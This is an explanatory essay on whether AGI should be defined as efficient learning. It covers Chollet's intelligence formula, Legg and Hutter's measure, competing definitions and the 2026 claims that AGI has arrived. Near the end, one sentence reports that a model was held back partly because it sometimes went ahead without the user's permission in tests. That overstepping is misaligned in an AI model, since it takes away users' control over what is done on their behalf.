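# Artificial general intelligence defined as efficient learning, and the argument that AI systems learn less efficiently than humans

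## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth or the adaptability of human intelligence, and researchers disagree about which of the two should define it. Those who choose adaptability usually mean the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Many of them argue that current AI systems are not general because they need enormous amounts of training, and that current methods will not make them general.

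Proponents of the argument often use driving as an example. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the AI researcher Yann LeCun observed that a teenager who has never driven needs about 20 hours of practice, whereas the best driving systems at the time needed millions or billions of labelled examples and still drove less reliably. He made the same comparison in 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun pushes back on AGI hype at India AI Summit*. Hardly anyone denies that the two figures are far apart, but people dispute whether the comparison is fair, because the 20 hours leave out the sixteen or so years the teenager has already spent seeing, moving about and riding in other people's cars.

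### How a model comes to have a skill

Most of the argument concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that the leading models have roughly five trillion parameters. The formula takes in text as tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and gives a probability for each token that might come next.

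Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting the parameters. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts the parameters very slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model gains any skill in grammar or arithmetic without explicit lessons, because that skill helps it predict the next token. LeCun had worked for years on training systems by prediction from video. In *Learning Abstractions*, his published conversation with James Manyika (2026), he says he was surprised that such a simple method worked so well for text.

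A pretrained model continues text, so developers use post-training to adapt it to particular jobs. They can pay experts to write good answers and train the model to predict them. They can also have the model produce many answers, ask people to rate them, and adjust the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Where a computer can check the answer, such as by testing whether a program runs, they don't need human raters. Patel describes this last method as a way of manufacturing data, in which the developer uses computation to find attempts that pass the check, then trains the model to predict them. The model may need hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single practice problem, whereas a student might do it once or twice.

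The method works only if the model already has some chance of producing a correct answer, so developers also buy worked examples from human specialists in many fields. Patel points to job advertisements for people who will turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic paperwork for company mergers. LeCun objects to the whole approach because there are endless possible questions. Developers can cover the common ones, but a model that seemed brilliant on those may produce nonsense on a rarer one outside its training.

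After post-training, a model's parameters stay fixed until the developer trains it again. A user can still teach the model something, in a sense, by putting the material in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. According to the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a leading model will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its manual once. The new information affects only the intermediate numbers the model computes while working on that prompt, and the effect ends with the session unless someone saves the material and supplies it again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes Patel's account of this happening when he drafted an essay with a model. The model's suggestions became good after he had rewritten several bad paragraphs, but by the end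 of the session it had lost everything it had picked up about his style.

There are at least two valid ways to count how many examples a model needed to learn a skill. One includes everything it has seen since its parameters were random numbers, which comes to trillions of tokens. The other includes only what it had to see after it was trained, which may be a page. For a person, we can similarly count a whole lifetime or an afternoon's instruction. Much of the disagreement over the driving example comes from counting one way for the human and the other way for the machine.

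### Having a skill and being able to acquire one

A test of present skill ranks a chess computer and a bright ten-year-old in the wrong order if the aim is to find out which can learn. The computer beats most of its owners at chess but will never learn draughts, whereas the child could become a tax accountant despite being able to do almost none of the job now.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the benchmark organisation's account of its tests, bases its case on this distinction. It argues that with unlimited prior knowledge or training data, developers can make a system as skilled at a given task as they like, which hides how well the system generalises. Similarly, if two students get the same exam mark, the mark doesn't show that one prepared for a weekend and the other for four years.

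The clearest examples come from games. Reinforcement learning, in which a program plays repeatedly and adjusts itself according to the results, has produced superhuman players of particular games, sometimes after millions of rounds. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues argue that small changes to a game's design can make such a program fail, and that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has never seen. The claim about language models describes the models of its time, and a better model could overturn it, but the distinction between skill at a task and efficiency in learning it would still hold.

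### What "efficient" can mean

Efficient learning can mean learning from few examples, or learning with little computation, energy or money. A learner that is efficient in one of these ways may not be efficient in the others. Writers on the subject switch between these meanings, sometimes within a paragraph.

Suppose a grower wants a program that tells ripe tomatoes from unripe ones in photographs. Program A learns to do this from 50 labelled photographs, but processes them so extensively that training takes ten days on a 500-watt machine. Program B needs 50,000 photographs, but processes each one only once, and finishes in an hour on the same machine. A is a thousand times more efficient than B in its use of examples, but 240 times less efficient in computation and energy, since it uses 120 kilowatt-hours and B uses half a kilowatt-hour. If B ran on an older machine that drew ten times the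 power for the same work, it would use ten times as much energy but the same amount of computation.

Which program is cheaper depends on the prices of labelled photographs and electricity. If labelling a photograph costs ten cents and a kilowatt-hour costs twenty cents, A costs $29 and B costs a little over $5,000. If the labelled photographs already exist and are free, A costs $24 and B costs ten cents.

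Text has mostly been cheap for developers of language models, so they have had little reason to economize on it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that going over the same text up to four times teaches a model almost as much as the same amount of training on fresh text, but that developers have usually still found fresh text more economical. Models are therefore trained on so much data partly because of the price of text, and a developer short of text would train differently. It is harder to say how much of the data use this explains.

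Efficiency in examples is usually called sample efficiency, meaning how few examples or interactions a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that the term may be a crude label for a tangle of different capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, distinguishes two abilities, which are getting a lot out of each correction and judging whether one's own attempt went well. A learner that judges its own attempts poorly needs someone else to supply more of the corrections, however much it gets out of each one.

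### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. General intelligence is, or requires, the efficient acquisition of skills.
2. Present AI systems acquire skills much less efficiently than humans do.
3. Greater scale and known methods will not remove the shortfall.

Therefore present systems are not AGI, and their development will not lead to AGI.

The phrase "is, or requires" in premise 1 covers two different claims. The first is a definition. ARC Prize, drawing on the work of the AI researcher François Chollet, defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. Under this definition, no display of skill could refute the premise, because a machine that did every job after extremely inefficient training would not count as AGI. The second is a claim about the world, that general intelligence requires efficient learning, and the same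 machine would prove it wrong.

Premise 1 also has to specify how efficiently a system must learn to count as AGI. If the threshold is human-level efficiency, as ARC Prize holds, then any real shortfall disqualifies a system. If the threshold is lower, a system could learn less efficiently than humans, as premise 2 claims, and still be AGI. "Efficient" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. If premise 1 is about how many examples a system needs, then the amount of electricity a training run uses is irrelevant to premise 2.

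Patel defends premises 2 and 3. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes premise 2, arguing that most of the startling ratios compare a person already shaped by evolution and years of learning with a network that starts from random numbers. According to the paper, real improvements remain to be made, but most will probably reduce the number of examples needed by using more computation. Patel replies that, however one counts evolution, even a fully pretrained model needs far more material to learn each further skill than an educated person does. For example, a programmer does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

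Even if premise 3 is true of every method known today, the conclusion would be false if present AI systems helped to discover a more efficient method that led to AGI. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* grants that today's algorithms need a great deal of data, but it expects AI systems to become superhuman at AI research first and then to find a learning algorithm that needs much less. Patel asks in the same essay whether inefficient learners can do that research, but does not answer the question.

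### Three conclusions that need different premises

People draw different conclusions from this shortfall in learning. Some conclude only that the term "AGI" does not apply to current systems. Others predict that AGI is a long way off, and still others that much human work is safe from automation. A person can hold any one of these views without the other two.

The conclusion that current AI systems are not AGI rests only on premises 1 and 2, and requires no claim about the future. It depends on how AGI is defined. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving the company, says he would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get unstuck. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick instead asks whether a system is as good as most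 human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. By that test, he finds Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. How much training the model took is not part of his test, so he and Tworek could agree on the facts and still reach different conclusions.

The forecast depends mainly on premise 3 and on an estimate, not contained in the premises, of how long it will take to find something better. LeCun gives such an estimate in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He calls the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" and says that within five years researchers might at the very best be convinced they are on a good path. His reasons are that machines first need a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of their actions, and that AI has turned out harder than expected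 for 70 years. The second reason would support the same caution about almost any proposal.

Others who agree that something is missing give different dates. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Patel gave even odds of an AI that learns a job's details and preferences as well as a person does by 2032, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo chose an earlier date because he thought AI systems would by then be speeding up the research that solves the problem, not because he thought the problem was smaller. Knowing how far AI falls short of human learning doesn't settle their disagreement, because the missing method could be found next year or take decades.

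The claim that human work is safe does not depend on premise 1, since an employer does not care whether the system that replaces an accountant counts as AGI. The claim does require that work keeps presenting situations for which nobody could have trained a system in advance, and that training a system inefficiently for the rest would be unprofitable. Patel insists on premise 2 but rejects the claim about profitability, because a developer can train a system for common tasks once, at enormous expense, and spread the cost over billions of uses. No employer could train a person that way, because the person would be old before the training ended and could then work on only one thing at a time.

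Driving is usually offered as proof of the shortfall, but it doesn't fit this conclusion well. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, has worked on the problem for more than 15 years. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) puts its total at 200 million driverless miles, though that is the distance its cars have covered, not the distance they needed in order to learn. The process has been slow, but the cars now carry passengers without a driver, so in this case slow learning made automation late and expensive without preventing it.

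Patel thinks that how much of a job is unforeseeable depends more on the job than on the AI. He counts software engineering among the occupations where problems far from the training data come up every day, and says he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

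## Competing definitions of AGI

Premise 1, that general intelligence is or requires the efficient acquisition of skills, competes with definitions that leave out efficiency. Both kinds of definition go back to the earliest uses of the term "AGI". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant machines that could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The book's description of AGI included learning to solve problems that the system knew nothing about when it was created.

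### Reward in every possible environment

Legg later worked out the most abstract of the definitions with Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person, that acts in some environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Its intelligence is its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they express as a single number:

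$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with rewards scaled so that no agent can collect more than 1 in total. $\mu$ is any one environment in $E$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in it. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The formula multiplies each expected reward by a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, then adds up the results. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

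Although the formula has no term for learning, the agent enters each environment without knowing its rules, so a fast learner can collect reward that a slow one misses. But the formula does not account for anything that happened beforehand, so a developer could prepare the agent with any amount of data without lowering its score.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find $K$ for every environment. Another difficulty, raised in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. If switching machines shortens an environment's program by 20 bits, the environment's weight rises about a millionfold. With a suitable machine, any agent can come out as optimal.

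### Work and human abilities

OpenAI chose a much more practical test in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition however much data it needed to learn each job. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that nobody could assess such a system, because the set of tasks to check keeps growing.

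In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. Their performance scale starts at Emerging, roughly the level of an unskilled person. Competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult, Expert and Virtuoso mean the 90th and 99th percentiles, and Superhuman means better than everyone. A system is general at a given level if it performs at that level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), they reserved Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, for what most people had meant by AGI.

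Google DeepMind's 2026 framework (Burnell et al.) replaces the ladder with a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. An evaluator would give the same unpublished tasks for each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system that does worse than people in any faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence.

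Burnell and colleagues define learning as the ability to acquire knowledge or skills through experience, study or instruction. They add that a robust system should keep what it learns, whereas many current systems learn only during training or within a prompt. They judge what a system can do, not how it does it, so the data used to build it do not affect the result. They found few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition, and the profiles they published were of hypothetical systems.

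*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

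GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and seven out of ten for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Both models got zero for long-term memory storage, which includes recalling a story after a delay and continuing to apply a user's correction without a reminder. A model that scores zero there can't score above 90% overall. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, and both are about a year older than the systems now in dispute.

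### Adaptation

Since the 1990s, Pei Wang has developed a definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite processing power, must respond in time to be useful, and must handle unforeseen tasks. A machine that could look up the right response to every situation it would ever meet would need no intelligence in this sense. Bennett builds on this idea by defining an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, where adaptability includes both how fast a system adapts and how much energy it uses.

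In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), Goertzel modified Legg and Hutter's measure, which favours simple environments. He weights environments and goals by how much they matter in the setting of interest, and divides the agent's performance on each goal by the computation it uses. An agent that achieves 60% of a goal with ten units of computation gets 6 percentage points per unit, while one that achieves 90% with 1,000 units gets 0.09, so the first scores about 67 times as high. Using little computation is different from learning from few examples, so the tomato-sorting program that learned from 50 photographs but ran for ten days would do badly by his measure.

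Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop generality as a goal and replace it with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, except that they reject both the word "general" and human ability as the standard.

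Speed is different from sample efficiency, though. A program that masters a game in an hour by playing a million simulated rounds learns quickly but uses experience inefficiently. Goldfeder and colleagues welcome this kind of self-play as a way to exceed human performance. Elsewhere they write of efficiency "under realistic resource constraints", but they do not settle which resource matters most or what makes a task useful.

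### Whether human intelligence is general

They give up on generality because, they argue, people don't have it either. Evolution adapted humans to a narrow set of tasks, and people notice only the tasks they can do. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but ordinary computers beat him easily, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. On this view, a definition that models generality on human abilities contradicts itself.

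Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved something more specific in 1997. Take every possible function $f$ from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs, and count each function equally. For any two search algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$ that never try the same input twice,

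$$\sum_f P(d^y_m\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d^y_m\mid f,m,a_2)$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs tried and $d^y_m$ is the sequence of outputs found. Averaged over all functions, then, both algorithms do equally well by any measure that depends only on those outputs.

Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning from examples. For example, three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a learner opens two and finds a 1 in each. The last box could still contain either number. If all arrangements were equally likely at the start, both numbers are now equally likely, and no method can predict the last box better than a coin toss.

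The theorem's result depends on counting every function equally. Most of the functions in the sum have no pattern to learn, whereas the same arithmetic, physics and grammar recur throughout the problems people care about. Legg and Hutter don't count environments equally, so the theorem does not stop one agent from outscoring another on their measure. It also doesn't rule out a single learner that is good at every human job.

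Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a learner that has mastered arithmetic can use it in both accounting and carpentry. Their empirical evidence is better. Training on several tasks at once can worsen performance when the tasks compete for the same parameters, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, owed its success to a design aimed at that one problem. Such cases are a reason to prefer specialists, but they don't show that a capable generalist is impossible.

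Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that the critics confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that brains are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time, memory and attention they actually have.

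Hassabis's condition of "enough time, memory and data" removes the limits that make efficiency matter. A machine that needed a million examples where a person needs ten could satisfy it. His reply therefore defends the generality of human intelligence in a way that makes premise 1 irrelevant. But premise 1 does not require human intelligence to be universally general. It requires only a human standard of learning to compare machines with, and that standard exists whether or not "general" is the right word for people.

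### Two invented systems

Suppose System A does almost every job better than the people who now hold it, without supervision. It needed millions of examples to learn each job, and it needs another training run of that size to learn anything lasting. System B can hold a conversation and do a few simple tasks, but it learns any new skill in an afternoon from one teacher, keeps it, and ends up better at it than the teacher.

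| Definition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No pass mark; weak in unfamiliar environments | No pass mark; probably the higher score |
| OpenAI's charter | AGI | Not AGI until it has learned most jobs |
| *Levels of AGI* | Passes on most tasks, fails on learning new skills | Not AGI yet; too few skills |
| Burnell and colleagues | Falls short in learning | Falls short in knowledge of the world |
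| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI; no marks for memory storage | Not AGI until it has acquired general knowledge |
| Wang | Little intelligence, despite its skills | Intelligent |
| Goertzel | No pass mark; depends on computation used | No pass mark; depends on computation used |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Does not qualify | Qualifies, if it can also learn useful tasks beyond human range |
| Chollet | Not AGI | AGI |

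System B would soon meet OpenAI's definition, because efficient learning can produce breadth. At one occupation per afternoon, it could learn a thousand in under three years, or in a single afternoon if a thousand copies each learned a different one. System A would still not meet Chollet's definition however many jobs its developers added, because acquiring breadth inefficiently doesn't make a system an efficient learner.

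In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that such definitions are more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong. Carnap found that disputes about "probability" mixed up two concepts, how strongly evidence confirms a claim and how often an event occurs in the long run, and he gave each its own name. The term "AGI" may need to be split in the same way, since Systems A and B each fit someone's definition but otherwise have little in common.

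Aguilera Briones similarly tested a claim people actually make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. He could not judge it under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He alone chose and scored the definitions, so other assessors might score them differently.

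### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later look back on the model as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026). He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

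The AGI Society, a research association, noted on 10 September in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition or a test. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes OpenAI's charter definition to Brockman but misstates it as systems generally smarter than humans. It also notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February and had supplied the chips for Astra. This gives Huang an interest in the claim, which doesn't make it false but is a reason to want a definition from someone else.

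The AGI Society compared Astra's results against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. For some of the oldest, such as Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also distinguished Astra from a more capable internal model to which OpenAI attributed a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Astra helped to formalise and check that proof, but this division of work does not show that either system has the full range of abilities involved.

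The evidence on OpenAI's charter definition is incomplete. AGI Society lists a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but a percentage of tasks completed doesn't show that a system outperforms people at most paid work. The definition's requirement of high autonomy is also hard to apply, because a system can act autonomously without its developer trusting it to run unsupervised. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission in tests.

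The definitions based on human abilities suggest that Astra is not yet AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* observes that what Astra learns in a session disappears when the session ends. If that holds for ordinary use, Astra would lose most or all of the marks that Hendrycks and colleagues give for long-term storage, unless an assessor accepted saved notes as memory. The case that Astra is AGI is strongest under the adaptive definitions, because Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

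Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up, where success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that several of the ten describe superintelligence, and that Marcus had already helped to write another definition, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. The complaint has some force, since a critic who changes tests can always find one that a new model fails, but Huang's claim still lacks a definition.

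Forrester, a research and advisory firm, calls Astra "barely competent" AGI. Its August 2025 criteria require only that a system at this stage work within a specific domain under close supervision. Most other definitions would require more. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived even earlier, with the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even though they did many of them poorly. He treats generality as separate from skill, so a weak system can count as general while a superhuman calculator does not.

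In October 2026, Hassabis moved his forecast for AGI forward to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Earlier in the year, he had listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. He defines AGI by the cognitive tasks a system can do, but two of these problems, continual learning and memory, concern learning and retaining what has been learned.

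Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, treats efficiency as the test of intelligence. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and that it would be more compact than people, have read far less and learn much better. This standard is stricter than premise 1 requires, because a machine that needed to read as much as a person does would fail it.

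## Intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. He proposes a formula for measuring this efficiency.

### How developers buy skill

Chollet leaves skill itself out of the definition because developers can "buy" it, for example by building knowledge into a system. An engineer can work out how to solve a type of IQ-test puzzle and write the solution as a program, which will then score well. But the engineer did the intelligent work, and Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

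The other way is to supply more training data. Chollet's example is a program that stores every situation it has encountered along with a good response, and responds to a new situation with the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited practice games, this program could master any video game. But its ability to deal with something new depends entirely on how it measures similarity, which storing more games doesn't change.

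He thought the leading game-playing systems of 2019 were closer to this lookup program than their publicity suggested. OpenAI Five had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top professionals. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

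Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and probably could have learned many other things in the same way. A chess program may have reached the same strength by a method that works only for chess. Chollet uses this difference to answer the complaint that critics stop calling an achievement intelligent as soon as a machine manages it. He thinks the complaint confuses the program with the intelligence of the researchers who built it.

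### The learner and what it produces

The formal version separates the learner from the skill it acquires. It has three parts, which the tomato-sorting example can illustrate.

The task is to sort tomatoes. It generates situations (photographs), and a scoring function gives each response a score and some feedback. The intelligent system is the learner, here a neural network and its training procedure. The learner produces the skill program, a finished sorter that labels each photograph "ripe" or "unripe". In Chollet's terms, the sorter can be skilled, but only the learner can be intelligent.

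During the training phase, the following steps repeat:

1. The task generates a photograph.
2. The intelligent system produces a skill program without having seen that photograph.
3. The skill program gives its answer.
4. The scoring function returns a score and feedback.
5. The intelligent system uses the photograph, the answer and the feedback to update itself. The task updates too, which matters in a game, where each move changes the position.

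In the evaluation phase, the last skill program runs on new photographs without the learner's help. Its skill is its average total score over all the evaluations the task could generate. A school exam differs because a child can keep learning while answering, so Chollet would treat it as more training, without feedback.

### Measuring information in bits

The formula needs a common unit for knowledge, experience and difficulty. Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did, and writes $H(s)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces a string of symbols $s$. If $s$ is a million zeros, $H(s)$ is small because a very short program can print them. For the results of a million coin tosses, it is almost certainly about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can produce them.

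A second quantity, $H(s_1|s_2)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces $s_1$ when given $s_2$ as input. If $s_2$ is a novel and $s_1$ is the same novel with one name changed, this length is very short. Since a program is a string, the same method can measure how much of one program is already contained in another.

**Generalization difficulty** compares what worked in training with what the test requires. Suppose all the training photographs show red varieties of tomato. The shortest program that sorts them correctly may amount to "red means ripe", and it will fail on a variety that is yellow when ripe. Chollet's formula is

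$$GD^{\theta}_{T,C}=\frac{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T}\mid TrainSol^{opt}_{T,C})}{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T})}$$

where $T$ is the task, $\theta$ is the level of skill required, and $C$ is the curriculum, meaning the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training. $Sol^{\theta}_{T}$ is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the evaluation, and $TrainSol^{opt}_{T,C}$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. If an adequate sorter takes 1,000 bits, and someone who already has the "red means ripe" program needs another 800 bits to produce it, the difficulty is 0.8. If "red means ripe" were good enough for the test, the difficulty would be zero.

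Chollet measures difficulty from the simplest rule that fits the training data, which does not always work best on new cases, though people often expect it to. In his example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Bennett says that Chollet equates simplicity with generality, but this part of Chollet's definition assumes that the simplest rule may not be the most general.

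The final formula uses a version of difficulty that also takes account of the learner's initial state, $IS_{t=0}$:

$$GD^{\theta}_{IS,T,C}=\frac{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T}\mid TrainSol^{opt}_{T,C},\,IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T})}$$

Chollet calls this developer-aware difficulty because it accounts for anything the developer built into the learner. If the tomato learner came with some knowledge of yellow varieties, the missing part might fall to 750 bits and the difficulty to 0.75.

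**Priors** are the share of the solution that the learner's initial state already supplies:

$$P^{\theta}_{IS,T}=\frac{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T})-H(Sol^{\theta}_{T}\mid IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T})}$$

A learner has priors of 0.1 if its initial state reduces the remaining work from 1,000 bits to 900. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so giving a tomato sorter an encyclopedia of naval history would add almost nothing to its priors.

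**Experience** is the relevant new information that the learner receives during training. At each step $t$, it is the amount by which the new data could shorten the remaining work:

$$E^{\theta}_{IS,T,t}=H(Sol^{\theta}_{T}\mid IS_{t})-H(Sol^{\theta}_{T}\mid IS_{t},data_{t})$$

The total adds up the steps and divides by the length of the solution:

$$E^{\theta}_{IS,T,C}=\frac{1}{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T})}\sum_{t}E^{\theta}_{IS,T,t}$$

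Irrelevant data and repetitions of what the learner has already absorbed do not count as experience. If the learner fails to absorb a useful fact, however, the fact is still new to it the next time and counts again. A slow learner can therefore accumulate experience greater than 1, meaning it was shown more relevant information during training than the whole solution contains.

### The intelligence formula

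Putting these together, Chollet defines the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks as

$$I^{\theta_T}_{IS,scope}=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\in scope}\big[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T\,R_T\,\big]$$

where $R_T$ is shorthand for the system's expected efficiency in learning task $T$:

$$R_T=\sum_{C\in Cur_T^{\theta_T}}P_C\,\frac{GD^{\theta_T}_{IS,T,C}}{P^{\theta_T}_{IS,T}+E^{\theta_T}_{IS,T,C}}$$

The fraction on the right divides the difficulty of the generalization by the information the system used, which is priors plus experience. The set $Cur_T^{\theta_T}$ contains all curricula that bring the system up to the required skill $\theta_T$ on task $T$, and $P_C$ is the probability that the system goes through a given curriculum (with other subscripts, $P$ means priors). The sum is an expected value in which failures count as zero, so a system that reaches the required skill only half the time scores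 about half as much as one that always reaches it.

The formula multiplies the result by the required skill $\theta_T$ and by $\omega_T$, the value the measurer places on reaching that skill. $Avg$ then averages over every task in the chosen scope. Chollet also gives a second version that replaces the required skill with the highest skill the system can reach on each task.

For example, suppose two systems always reach the required skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.75. Both have priors of 0.1, but System C needs experience of 0.2 and System D needs experience of 0.5.

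$$\text{C: }\frac{0.75}{0.1+0.2}=2.5\qquad\qquad\text{D: }\frac{0.75}{0.1+0.5}=1.25$$

C scores twice as high as D, even though their finished skill programs perform equally well, because C generalized twice as much per unit of relevant information. D needed two and a half times as much experience as C, but the relevant information also includes the priors they share, so the ratio of their scores is 2 rather than 2.5.

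A system with priors of 0.4 and experience of 0.2 would have the same total as D, so building in its knowledge would not raise its score. Its score might even be lower, because prior knowledge can also reduce the developer-aware difficulty in the numerator. A system that starts with the complete solution has a difficulty of zero, so it scores zero on that task however well it performs.

### Why the standard is human

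Chollet rejects a universal scale like the one Legg and Hutter proposed and says that any measure of intelligence needs a chosen range of tasks. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. If researchers tested people at running, swimming and throwing, the results would probably correlate, and "fitness" would be a sensible name for what they had in common. But even the fittest person could not survive on Venus or at the bottom of the ocean. Human bodies can adapt only within a narrow range of conditions, and Chollet thinks the same is true of human minds.

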